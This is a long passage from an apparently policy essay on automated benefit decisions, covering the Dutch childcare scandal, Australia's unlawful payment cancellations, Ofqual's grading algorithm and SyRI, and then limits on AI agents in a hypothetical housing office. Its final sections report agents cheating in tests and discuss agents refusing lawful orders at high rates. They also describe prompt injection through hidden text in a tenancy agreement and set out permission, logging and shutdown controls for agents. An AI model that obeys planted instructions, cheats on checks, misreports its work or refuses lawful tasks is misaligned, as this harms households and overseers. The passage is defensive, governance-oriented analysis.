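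Between 2012 and 2019, the administration judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence, a label that usually ruled out an affordable repayment plan. The label was unjustified in 94% of cases, for example because there was no clear evidence or nobody had properly recorded a reason.

Before the law passed, advisers at the Council of State objected that it lacked a general hardship clause. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but the administration did not actively offer it and expected parents to apply. That same year the administration's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, described serious problems in an internal memo. Officials left the memo out of a file where it belonged, and parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020.

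Appeals did not stop the practice either. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax administration appealed, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Officials apparently also withheld general instructions from the files they gave the courts. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### What the software caused

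The model affected which parents officials investigated, while the all-or-nothing approach determined how much those parents had to repay. A neutral model would have spread the debts more evenly between nationalities, but they would have been just as ruinous. If officials had applied a proportionate rule, a parent who could not document €500 of childcare would have owed a few hundred euros, although the biased model would still have discriminated. The parents at the childminding agency would have suffered under any model, because a team of officials had targeted them.

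The law had no general hardship clause, which made harsh decisions easy, but it probably did not require them. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argued in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that the law did not oblige the tax office to make such demands or the courts to approve them. The Council of State's change of position supports him, because it adopted a proportionate reading of the law in 2019, before parliament amended it. The parliamentary committee blamed the tax administration, the legislature and the courts. The Venice Commission did not try to establish which failing caused which harm, so the model's share of the harm is uncertain.

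### The repair operation in 2026

About 70,000 parents have asked the Dutch government to recognise them as victims. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 and spent around €6.9 billion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to parliament. The available budget was €11.6 billion. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and the average payment after a full assessment is about €40,400. The total cost also includes further damages, debt relief and staff, who numbered more than 2,300 in early 2025.

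The government first used a quick test to pay people sooner. The test rejected 14,805 parents whom a full assessment later recognised as victims, and they made up about a third of all victims. A quick test is useful for speeding up payments, but this one was clearly too unreliable to be grounds for refusing anyone.

The repair then developed its own backlog of appeals, with parents waiting for decisions on 8,703 objections at the end of 2025. Courts had ordered the agency to decide by a set date 17,937 times, and it had missed the date 14,083 times. A late agency normally owes a penalty, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. At the housing office, a better remedy would be to start provisional payments when a review runs late, so that the household does not bear the cost of the delay.

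More than 20,000 parents have applied for additional damages. Under the original committee, their claims would have taken at least another ten to twenty years, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament. The government therefore moved waiting parents to two faster routes. One is a government website that can produce an offer within a month. The other is a foundation that works from the parent's own account and takes about three times as long. Four in five parents choose the foundation, which completes around 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675, as Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September.

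Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary in charge of the repair. In October she still aimed to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government was likely to miss that target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

### When to leave a decision closed

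An agency cannot keep every decision open forever, because households need to know that the money they have spent is theirs, and old evidence disappears. But the same time limit should apply to both sides, so that if an agency can reclaim five years of overpaid benefits, a household can also claim five years of benefits it was owed.

Cost is a weaker reason to refuse a search for wrongful refusals than it appears, because the office already owed the arrears and only the administrative work is an extra expense. If an official's time costs €50 an hour, rereading a file for 80 minutes costs about €67. If each wrongful refusal has cost a household €2,160 over a year, the search returns more to households than it costs when more than about 3% of the refusals are wrong. At the invented office, where 15% are wrong, rereading all 60,000 refusals would cost €4 million and could return up to €19.4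 million.

It is harder to judge whether a decision should be final when the mistake favoured the person who received the money. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 Dutch parents had wrongly received compensation. If that is correct, they received at least €600 million in total, because the minimum payment was €30,000 per parent. The disputed cases involve parents whose allowance the tax office had stopped, saying they had not answered its letters. The agency handling compensation could not show that the tax office had sent the letters, and this counted in the parents' favour. Postal records now exist for some of the letters.

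Palmen rejects NRC's account. In her letter, she argues that the records show only that the tax office posted a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. Finding out would mean repeating every full assessment, which she refuses to do because the government had promised recognised parents that it would not reopen their cases. Her refusal is reasonable, since the parents relied on that promise and the work would delay people who are still waiting, but taxpayers may have lost a great deal of money. The housing office could limit this risk by immediately paying arrears that its own records prove, and checking the evidence before it pays larger sums for other losses.

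## Changing, suspending and ending the delegation

Paying arrears to wrongly refused households does not stop the program from wrongly refusing others. Someone also has to change the program, suspend it or take away its power to decide. An agency may also have to act when the law changes, because a lawful program can become unlawful if it isn't updated.

### When the law changed and the program did not

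Until April 2022, Australian law required the government to reduce or cancel the benefit of jobseekers who repeatedly missed appointments or other obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official had to consider each person's circumstances first. Nobody changed the computer system, which went on cancelling payments automatically. By July 2024, when the employment department paused these cancellations, 964 people had lost their benefit unlawfully, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

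The department's policy staff had assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the draft as "critically important". It raised no further concerns after the department replied that the bill would not change existing processes.

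The system also had older faults. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) describes three incidents that harmed at least 1,326 people. Two came from the original 2018 design, which the code followed as specified. The third began in February 2024, when technicians repairing an earlier fault introduced a new one that affected 73 people.

Programmers had for years bypassed the system's rules engine and written fixes directly into the code, which left thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting instructions. The department had no register of the design and no dedicated budget for upkeep, so any change required extensive manual work across several databases. Deloitte expected further changes to cause more errors. Australia was preparing to resume this system's suspended penalties in October 2026.

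### Numbered versions and legal sign-off

An agency can avoid much of this by giving every version of its rules, thresholds and models a number, a date and a list of changes. The Home Office's *Complexity Application Routing Solution (Visits)* (2023), guidance for British visa staff, is a modest example, as version 4.0 lists the changes since the November 2021 guidance.

Lawyers do not need to study every update, since many only make the software faster or more secure. To find the updates that matter, the hypothetical housing-benefit office can run the old and new versions on last year's 200,000 applications and list every household whose result changes. If the list is empty, a technical manager can approve the update. Otherwise, the lawyer and caseworker who sign the register of rules should examine the changed cases before the director approves the version. If the programmers meant to change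 1,200 results but the list contains 1,300, the office should hold the update until someone has explained the other 100. A newly trained model always needs legal sign-off, because it may treat next year's applicants differently even if last year's results stay the same.

This comparison would have missed the Australian error of 2022, because the program's results did not change. An amendment to the law should therefore also trigger a review. The office can use the register to find every rule that relies on the amended provision, and the lawyer should sign those rules again even if nobody plans to change the program.

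The office also needs to be able to return to an earlier version of the program. It has to keep that version working and practise the switch, because a program that nobody has run for a year may be unable to read the tax agency's current files. The earlier version must also still be lawful. In Australia, returning to the 2021 program would not have helped, because it also cancelled payments automatically.

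### How quickly a faulty update comes to light

The invented office decides about 3,846 applications a week. Suppose its system decides all of them, and a faulty update raises the error rate from 5% to 15%, adding about 385 wrong decisions a week. If the office checks its decisions once a quarter, then even if the next check is certain to catch the fault, it will run for 6.5 weeks on average and cause about 2,500 extra errors.

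Now suppose updates always start on a Monday, and officials re-decide a random sample of the week's cases every Friday. Sampling 35 files a week takes about as much work over a year as the yearly audit sample of 1,825. On average, the weekly sample will contain fewer than two errors in a normal week and about five after the faulty update. If the check catches the fault with probability *d* each week, the fault lasts 1/*d* weeks and causes 385/*d* extra errors on average.

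| Files checked each week | Errors that set off the alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the fault each week | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4 or more | 5 | 79% | 490 |
| 35 | 5 or more | 1.5 | 62% | 620 |
| 35 | 6 or more | 0.4 | 43% | 890 |
| 100 | 10 or more | 1.5 | 94% | 410 |

If the office checks 35 files and raises an alarm at five errors, it prevents three-quarters of the damage that a quarterly check would allow. Checking 100 files every week prevents another 210 errors per faulty update but needs five to six more full-time posts. The office could instead check 100 files only in the four weeks after each update, which would take about 700 extra hours.

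The price of a false alarm depends on what the office does next. If it hands a week's applications to staff, who get 8% wrong rather than 5%, it adds about 115 errors, assuming it has enough staff at all. If it returns to the previous version, it only delays an improvement by a week or so. It should therefore go back a version first and suspend the system if the errors continue. (All these figures are invented.)

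The Australian scheme covered about 640,000 people a month and unlawfully cancelled the payments of only about 36 of them, so a small random sample would probably have missed the fault. But with so few cancellations, an official could have read each one before it took effect.

### Who has to act, and by when

People can know about a fault for a long time before anyone stops the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found a significant delay between the discovery of the unlawful cancellations and the decision to pause them. The department's IT staff had found an earlier fault in April 2020, but the department's published account dates that discovery to July 2023.

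An agency should therefore decide before launch which result will trigger a suspension, who must act on it and how soon. The housing office's instruction could read:

> If the Friday check finds five or more errors in 35 files, the head of operations restores the previous version before work starts on Monday. If the next check also finds five or more, the director suspends all automated decisions the same day.

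Neither official should need the minister's permission to suspend the delegation, or have to find the cause of the errors first. If the director has a good reason not to suspend it, for example that the errors came from a register that is already working again, she should have to send that reason to the audit office the same day.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused four kinds of penalty one by one between July 2024 and March 2025. Its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* attributes the pauses to concerns that the system was not operating as the law required. Those concerns gave the department reason to suspend related penalties together, and to resume each one only after checking it.

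A decision to pause also has to take effect in the software. After the department paused one kind of cancellation in September 2024, another 45 people still lost their payments. The department blamed errors in its internal processes and added daily manual checks. An agency can test for this before launch by suspending the system and counting any decisions that still go out.

Expiry dates address the opposite problem, inaction. In 2022 Australia's parliament also required the secretary to establish protections for people subject to automated employment services, but it set no deadline. The secretary delayed them to wait for a government-wide framework, and more than three years later the protections did not exist, while the automated penalties continued. With an expiry date, the system would lose its authority if the delay ran past that date.

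The housing office's authorising clause already expires after three years. Emergency fixes should expire sooner, perhaps after 30 days, so that programmers have to build them properly into the rules or remove them. That deadline would have limited the tangled code that Deloitte found.

### Three systems that governments ended

| System | In use from | Who forced the end | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
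| England's exam-grade algorithm | August 2020 | Students, parents and schools | 4 days from the first results |
| UK visa-streaming tool | 2015 | Two campaign groups | About 2 months from their legal claim |
| Dutch SyRI system | 2014, under its own law | A court, after civil-society groups sued | About 22 months from their legal claim |

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that schools submitted, partly based on each school's past results. The algorithm lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Students received their A-level results on 13 August. Four days later, Ofqual's chair announced that every student would get the higher of the school's grade and the algorithm's (Taylor, 2020, *Statement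 from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*).

The decision was quick but disorderly. Taylor told MPs how it was made in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). On Saturday afternoon Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, which it had agreed with the education department. The education secretary telephoned that evening to object, and Ofqual's board met at about ten o'clock. By Sunday evening the board had decided to use the schools' grades.

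Ofqual could do this in a weekend mainly because it already had replacement grades, which schools had submitted weeks earlier, so nobody had to reassess hundreds of thousands of students. The harm was also easy to see, because all students got their results on the same day and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. University places depended on the grades, so the decision was urgent. No student's grade fell because of the change. All four nations of the United Kingdom went back to the schools' grades, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*.

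The reversal also caused problems, and one MP on the committee was receiving many more complaints about its consequences than about the original A-level results. Ofqual might have avoided the reversal by acting earlier. The committee's chair asked why Ofqual had not compared the algorithm's results with the schools' grades before August. Taylor replied that Ofqual had examined anomalies in June but relied on appeals because its lawyers had advised that extra rules to correct the anomalies would be arbitrary. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that people had reviewed few individual results before students received them.

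The visa tool rated applications green, amber or red to show how closely officials should examine them. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with fewer than 49% of red ones, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). Applicants of certain nationalities automatically got a red rating. Each refusal counted as an "adverse event" against the applicant's nationality, so red ratings could lead to refusals that then justified more red ratings. Inspectors had warned in 2017 that the system had in practice become a decision-making tool.

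The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove challenged the Home Office's visa algorithm in court in June 2020, as Trendall reported in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge to ‘racist’ system* (2020). On 3 August, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. The visa service continued without it because officials were already deciding the applications. The Home Office rejected the allegations, and no court ruled on whether the tool was lawful, though Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm.

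The Home Office later reported that inspectors considered the old tool's ethical problems "designed out" of its successor. The minister Malhotra explained in *Visas* (2024), a written answer to parliament, that neither tool used AI. A rule on suspending or ending only AI systems would therefore apply to neither tool.

SyRI combined several public bodies' data to flag possible fraud. Because nobody separately informed the people it flagged, few of them had a reason to complain. Civil-society groups sued in March 2018 and won in February 2020, when The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation did not make the system transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, Rotterdam and some other municipalities had already stopped using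 SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case.

The ruling removed the legal basis for SyRI but left the general power to share data for fraud investigations in place. The court also declined to order the state to destroy all the data it had collected for SyRI. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* later found that the government had continued to use a slightly adapted SyRI in poor neighbourhoods. The minister responsible then announced an external review.

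A government that ends a system should therefore also prohibit the practice behind it, for example by forbidding any office to combine the same registers to select households for fraud checks. It also has to settle who will decide the unfinished cases and whether officials may still use the old scores. If the visa tool's successor had been trained on the earlier refusals, it could have flagged the same kinds of applicants as suspicious.

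### Why stopping gets harder

Ofqual could fall back on the schools' grades, and the Home Office on its visa officials. Amsterdam could drop Smart Check after a pilot because the model had not replaced its caseworkers. An agency that has relied on a system for ten years may have no such fallback.

At 80 minutes a file, the invented office would need 167 officials to decide all 200,000 applications. If it has kept only the 50 who examine proposed refusals and the system stops, they can decide about 1,150 applications a week, and the backlog grows by 2,700 a week. Refilling the other 117 posts at €50 an hour would cost €9.3 million a year, and the government has probably spent those savings elsewhere. The remaining officials may also have forgotten how to decide an ordinary application from the beginning.

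The office can prepare for a suspension without keeping all 167 officials. If a provisional award takes 15 minutes, fifty officials can handle about 6,150 applications a week, more than the office receives. They would make more mistakes, so they should use these short checks only to pay households that appear eligible, and leave refusals until later. The office could also set aside €1.4 million of the savings, enough to pay 117 temporary staff for eight weeks. Once a year it should switch the system off for a day and have officials decide that day's 800 applications by hand. (These figures are invented too.)

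### What to put in the contract

Dependence on a supplier makes stopping harder still. It can also make small corrections expensive, as it did with Houston's teacher scores. An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should settle these terms then:

| Term | What the supplier agrees to do | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Access to code and logs | Give the agency, its auditors and the courts the code, settings and decision logs | Nobody can trace the rule behind a refusal |
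| Audit rights | Let outsiders test the system with their own cases | The supplier chooses tests its product will pass |
| Notice of model changes | Announce changes 60 days ahead and keep the old version running for six months | Results change overnight, with no way back |
| Data export | Deliver all records every quarter in a format that other software can read | Case histories are stuck in the supplier's system |
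| Exit help | Support a move to another system for a year, at a price fixed in advance | The supplier sets its price once the agency cannot refuse |
| Support for a staffed fallback | Take part in shutdown drills and charge no usage fees during a suspension | The agency keeps a faulty system running because it is paying for it anyway |

Suppliers will charge for these promises, and some will refuse to keep an old model available. An agency can still use such a supplier's model to draft letters, but it should not let the model decide benefits.

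Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (May 2026) reports that British officials call their partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they plan to develop the tools further. The government has signed a deal with OpenAI and a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, both meant to improve public services. The label is harmless if the agency still gets enforceable terms, but a statement of shared aims would not give the agency the right to inspect a log or keep an old version of a tool.

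Building software in-house does not always avoid the problem. The British government's own tool for sorting consultation responses, Consult, runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. If OpenAI changes or withdraws that model, the tool may behave differently or stop working even though no official has altered the tool. An agency can also get stuck with software that its own staff maintain, as Australia's employment department did, so it should budget for upkeep every year.

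### How easy change should be

Frequent changes undermine equal treatment. If the housing office adjusts its refusal threshold every week, two identical households can get different answers because one applied on a Friday and the other on a Monday. The office should make policy changes on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, and apply them only to later applications. Only changes that correct a misreading of the rules should take effect immediately.

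Frequent changes also make a system harder to check. If the office replaces the program every month, its yearly audit sample includes only about 152 files for each version, and the margin of error grows from one percentage point to about 3.5.

Some delay can protect people. *An inspection of overstayers*, by the British immigration inspectorate ICIBI, notes that the Home Office changes its visa risk profiles in response to abuse, but with an inevitable lag and "understandable caution about unlawful discrimination". If officials could add a nationality to a risk profile in an afternoon, the change might harm applicants before any lawyer had reviewed it.

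Making a system easy to change also makes it easier for a government to misuse. A government that wanted to cut off an unpopular group would have to instruct many officials in an office run by people, and some might object or tell a journalist, whereas it may need only one programmer to change software. The housing office can make this harder by requiring legal sign-off, publication and a 30-day wait before any new version that could reduce or refuse awards takes effect, while letting one official return to an approved version at once. A court order or an urgent correction in households' favour should not have to wait.

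A minister could abuse the power to suspend the system by using it to stop payments. The statute should therefore require existing benefits to continue during a suspension and new applicants who appear eligible to receive provisional awards. The government would then bear most of the cost of a long suspension, which gives it a reason to repair the system quickly.

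## Setting limits for AI agents that act in many steps

When an office suspends ordinary software that decides benefits applications, it can see which applications the software has decided and which are still waiting. An AI agent chooses and takes its own steps towards a goal, so suspending it can leave unfinished work in several places. For example, the agent may already have asked a landlord for a document, changed an address and scheduled a payment. The office therefore needs to limit the steps the agent may take as well as the decisions it may make.

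The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026) describes how a person sets an agent's goal and boundaries, and the agent then plans the steps and uses other software to carry them out. The government officials in the working group that published it come from countries with different legal traditions and write in their own names. They think agents could bring real value to public services, but agree that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it.

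### What changes when a system takes many steps

Suppose the housing-benefit office asks an agent to keep awards up to date. The agent finds a second adult registered at an address and writes to the household. It gets no reply, marks the file incomplete and moves it to a queue that the payment program skips. The household's payments stop, although no step was a refusal and no letter announced a decision that the household could appeal. A statute can close this gap by defining a decision by its effect. Anything that reduces or stops a payment, or delays one beyond a fixed date, would then count as a decision, whatever steps led to it.

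Errors also add up over many steps. If the agent takes 20 steps in each case and gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰) without a mistake. In a year, about 36,400 of the office's 200,000 cases would contain at least one wrong step. To cut that share to 5%, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.74% of the time. (These figures are invented.) Real agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, but they can also write a wrong guess into the file, where the next program or official may treat it as fact.

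Agents built on language models are also vulnerable because they receive both their instructions and the documents they read as text. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) that an attacker can take control of such a system by planting instructions in material it retrieves. An applicant could upload a tenancy agreement with a line in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to record the rent as verified. An official looking at the page would not see the line.

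The office can reduce this risk by dividing the work. One model, with no access to any other system, reads the agreement and fills in fixed fields such as the rent and the starting date. The agent that can take action receives only those fields. A forged agreement could still include a false rent, but an instruction in it to make a payment would not reach the agent.

### The United Arab Emirates' programme

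In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates set a target of moving half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

The agents that the government launched in May have a more modest role, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026). One supports procurement teams, another helps check data and review taxes, a third finds information for customer-service staff, and the fourth manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems. None is described as deciding what a person is entitled to.

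Later plans extend further into government. In September the Cabinet approved 32 AI advisors that analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations. It also approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions with support from agents, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. In November it approved the assistant Mira as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services, as Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) reported. With an exclusive platform, people whose requests the assistant misinterprets need another way to get services, which Florida's online-only benefit application did not provide.

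Responsibility for running the programme is fairly clear. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees it, and the minister of Cabinet affairs chairs a taskforce. Each ministry has a team under its minister that also sets the targets and indicators for judging the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. A new authority for AI and data, which reports to the Cabinet, leads the national AI strategy and ensures that federal bodies comply with its standards, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*.

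All these bodies belong to the government that set the target, and their leaders have a reason to report good progress toward it. The April announcement says the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have since raised their own targets to 75%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Like paying teachers by test scores, rewarding ministers for speed can draw attention away from whatever is measured less well, such as wrongful refusals.

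Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that the strategy the Cabinet approved in late November aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half and improve the quality and accuracy of their output by 90%. Nobody outside the government can check the 90% figure without knowing the starting point and how the government counts errors. Federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year, so even one harmful error in every 100,000 would mean about 3,000 a year.

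The Cabinet's announcements from April to September explain who runs the programme, but not how a person can appeal against an agent's action or who pays for the harm it causes. They mention legal liability only in connection with a planned law on AI in health care. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), a page on the official portal, promises that agents will carry out authorised actions, protect privacy and provide human support when needed. That support does not amount to a right to a new decision, though existing remedies against government decisions may still apply.

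Participants at a discussion summarised in ORF Middle East's *Roundtable Roundup Agentic AI for Government Services* wanted people to be able to appeal decisions and reach a human decision-maker. The parties they considered holding responsible for an agent's actions included the developer, the company that integrated the system, the agency and the individual official. If a government doesn't settle who is responsible, each of them can blame the others, as Arkansas and its software supplier did.

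In December the UAE issued a law that requires human review of decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI generates, and does not let AI systems take over the decision-making powers of government authorities, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with April's talk of autonomous decision-making. The law's effect depends largely on what counts as review. A ministry that has to convert half its operations in two years and review everything the agents produce needs either many reviewers or very short reviews, and a minister judged on speed has reason to choose short reviews.

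### Other governments and Albania's AI "minister"

Few governments have given agents much power over people. Ukraine's agent mostly issues certificates that people ask for. In September 2026, Abu Dhabi's governing council held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, but its members still approved the policies, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). Egypt limited access in November by restricting the linking of government data to AI applications, according to Sky News Arabia's *مصر تقيد ربط البيانات الحكومية بتطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

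The white paper *The Agentic State* (2025) goes much further. It proposes agents for ten areas of government, including crisis response and rulemaking, and expects them to act with minimal human intervention. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) is more cautious about India, where people can already lose their benefits because of mistakes in digital identification. It suggests that agents find cases and assemble evidence, while people review any consequential decision, such as cancelling a pension.

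In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a software system called Diella as a minister who would keep corruption out of public procurement. Diella began as a chatbot at the state's information-society agency, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). It was not legally a minister, because Albania's constitution reserves that office for people eligible to sit in parliament. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the "virtual minister". A year after presenting Diella, Rama called it an "instrument" at the United Nations, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

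Rama therefore answers for what Diella does, which is a better arrangement than Diella's title suggests. But the title can lead a company that loses a contract to hold the wrong party responsible. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. By Diella's first anniversary, the agency that developed it was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Whatever the investigation finds, Diella still depends on the people who write its criteria and supply its data, even though software cannot take a bribe.

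### Permissions for an agent in the housing office

An agency can treat an agent like any other delegate and decide in advance what it may do alone. The invented office's permissions might look like this:

| Action | Alone? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tax and population registers | Yes | Only for households with an open case |
| Ask a household for a document | Yes | At most two requests per case, in approved wording |
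| Grant and pay an award | Yes | A rule-based program sets the amount; at most €540 per household per month |
| Pay a larger sum in arrears | No | An official approves it |
| Refuse, reduce, suspend or close a case | No | The agent prepares the file and an official decides |
| Refer a household to fraud investigators | No | An official decides |
| Correct a register | No | The agent reports the suspected error to the body that keeps the register |
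| Change its logs, rules or permissions | Never | Its account has no access to them |

Each agent needs its own account. If it used Eva Holm's login, the record would show that she had looked up a household's income when she had not. The office also has to ensure that an agent handing part of a task to another cannot grant more access than it has itself, and that officials cannot use an agent to obtain files they could not open directly.

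The table mostly separates acts the office can undo from acts it cannot, but the office should judge whether an act can be undone by its effect on the household. A poor household that has already spent a payment cannot easily return it, even if a program can reverse the payment in a second. Nobody can take back a letter that accuses someone of fraud. Grants are permitted because delay would hurt many eligible households, and the €540 cap, three months of the average award, keeps any debt fairly small.

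Capping how many payments an agent can make per hour limits the damage from faults that nobody foresaw. The office's system grants about 140,000 applications a year, or 70 an hour over an eight-hour day. Suppose the office allows 100 payments an hour and takes four hours to notice a fault. The agent can make at most 400 wrong payments in that time, worth €216,000. If it could make 10,000 payments an hour, the same fault could cost €21.6 million. (These figures are invented too.) The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, since fifty copies with a limit of 100 each could make 5,000 payments an hour.

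The payment program should enforce these limits, because the agent may fail to follow limits written in its instructions, or hidden text may override them. The registers and the payment program should also log what the agent read and did, because the agent's own account can be wrong, just as a language model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer.

The office should stop an agent by taking away its access, because a message asking it to stop would work only if the agent obeyed. The office also has to cancel the payments and letters the agent has scheduled, and stop any other agents it has started. The office can test this on a copy of the system with invented households by withdrawing access in the middle of a busy morning and counting the actions that still go through. Officials then need to check that the log alone is complete enough for them to find every half-finished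 case.

### Whether a human reviewer is enough

Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that adding a human reviewer no longer secures accountability. The reviewer often comes in at the end of the process, when the results already depend on earlier choices about goals, data and trade-offs. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible result when officials have already delegated the real decisions in the system's design.

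His hypothetical example is a city that lets one system coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and later lets it set its own intermediate goals. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrols increase where officers have recorded more incidents, so officers record still more there. No single decision is clearly wrong, so a reviewer who checked them one by one could approve them all.

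Santoro proposes that governments set limits, or "guardrails", before launch on what the system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and which results should force a review or a shutdown. Legislatures would set the basic constraints, agencies would apply them to each use, and suppliers would have to show how their product meets these constraints before winning a contract.

One objection to Santoro's argument is that reviewers do catch some errors, as screeners did with the child-welfare score in Allegheny County, an example he mentions. His argument is stronger when the fault is in the goal or the rule. For example, a reviewer following Robodebt's averaging rule would have approved its results.

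Relying mainly on decisions made before launch is also risky. Ministers approved Robodebt at the start, and its harm became clear through the people who received false debts. An agency needs complaints, appeals and checks of individual cases to discover that it authorised the wrong thing. Santoro accepts that guardrails make oversight meaningful but do not replace it, so the practical disagreement is about where officials should spend their time.

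In the hypothetical office, an agent that took 20 steps in each of 200,000 cases would take four million steps a year. Checking each step for one minute would occupy about 42 officials, leaving them no time to telephone a household or read a whole file. It makes more sense for officials to examine a case fully just before the office does something it cannot undo. They need to see the original documents as well as the agent's summary. Otherwise, even a decision the law reserves for a person may rest on facts the agent has already settled.

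### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the people in charge can change them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) therefore propose building agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which would loyally commit crimes at its principal's request. They prioritize this requirement for high-stakes settings such as government, and for core parts of the law, including constitutional and criminal law.

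When agents replace officials, a government loses people who might have refused to carry out an unlawful policy. Agents that refused clearly unlawful orders would restore part of the protection those people provided. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that such agents are now technically plausible because language models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, whereas earlier proposals required someone to translate each law into code. They would place legal duties directly on agents, which does not require giving agents rights.

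The difficulty is deciding whose reading of the law an agent should follow. Lawyers had warned against Robodebt, but the government later obtained a favourable opinion. An agent that accepted the government's legal advice would have kept issuing debts, while one that relied on its own reading might have refused. But then a model's interpretation, influenced by its maker's training, would have prevailed over an elected government's. The proposal works better for orders that no competent lawyer would defend, such as an order to delete records that a court has demanded.

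An agent may also lack the facts it needs to judge whether a request is lawful. A request for the addresses of 500 households could be for a routine mailing or for an unlawful list of a minister's critics. Someone who wants to hide an unlawful plan can divide it among several agents so that each part looks harmless.

Even a small rate of mistaken refusals would be a burden. As an invented example, suppose an office gives its agents a million orders, of which 100 are unlawful, and the agents refuse 99% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. They would refuse 99 unlawful orders and 9,999 lawful ones, so about 99 in every 100 refusals would be wrong. Staff would soon learn to treat a refusal as a technical fault and look for a way around it.

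The housing office could limit this problem by having the agent refuse only clearly unlawful orders and send doubtful ones to a lawyer. When it refuses an order, the agent should continue existing payments, since stopping work would harm the households the law protects. The audit office should receive a copy of each refusal and test whether each new version of the agent refuses unlawful orders, because the government could otherwise quietly remove the safeguard by retraining the agent or replacing its instructions.

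### What tests show about agents' conduct

Tests of current models show that an agency cannot assume an agent will be honest. In the December 2026 tracker from the security company Gray Swan, agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Because models differ this much, an agency has to choose and test a particular model, and its contract should name that model.

A housing office cannot predict how often an agent will cheat by multiplying these rates by its number of cases, because an ordinary benefit application may give the agent less opportunity to cheat than a test does. But an office can create such opportunities, for example by setting a deadline when a register is out of service. The agent might then mark a document as checked without opening it. Cheating rates also leave out honest mistakes, such as misreading the law or following an instruction hidden in a tenancy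 agreement.

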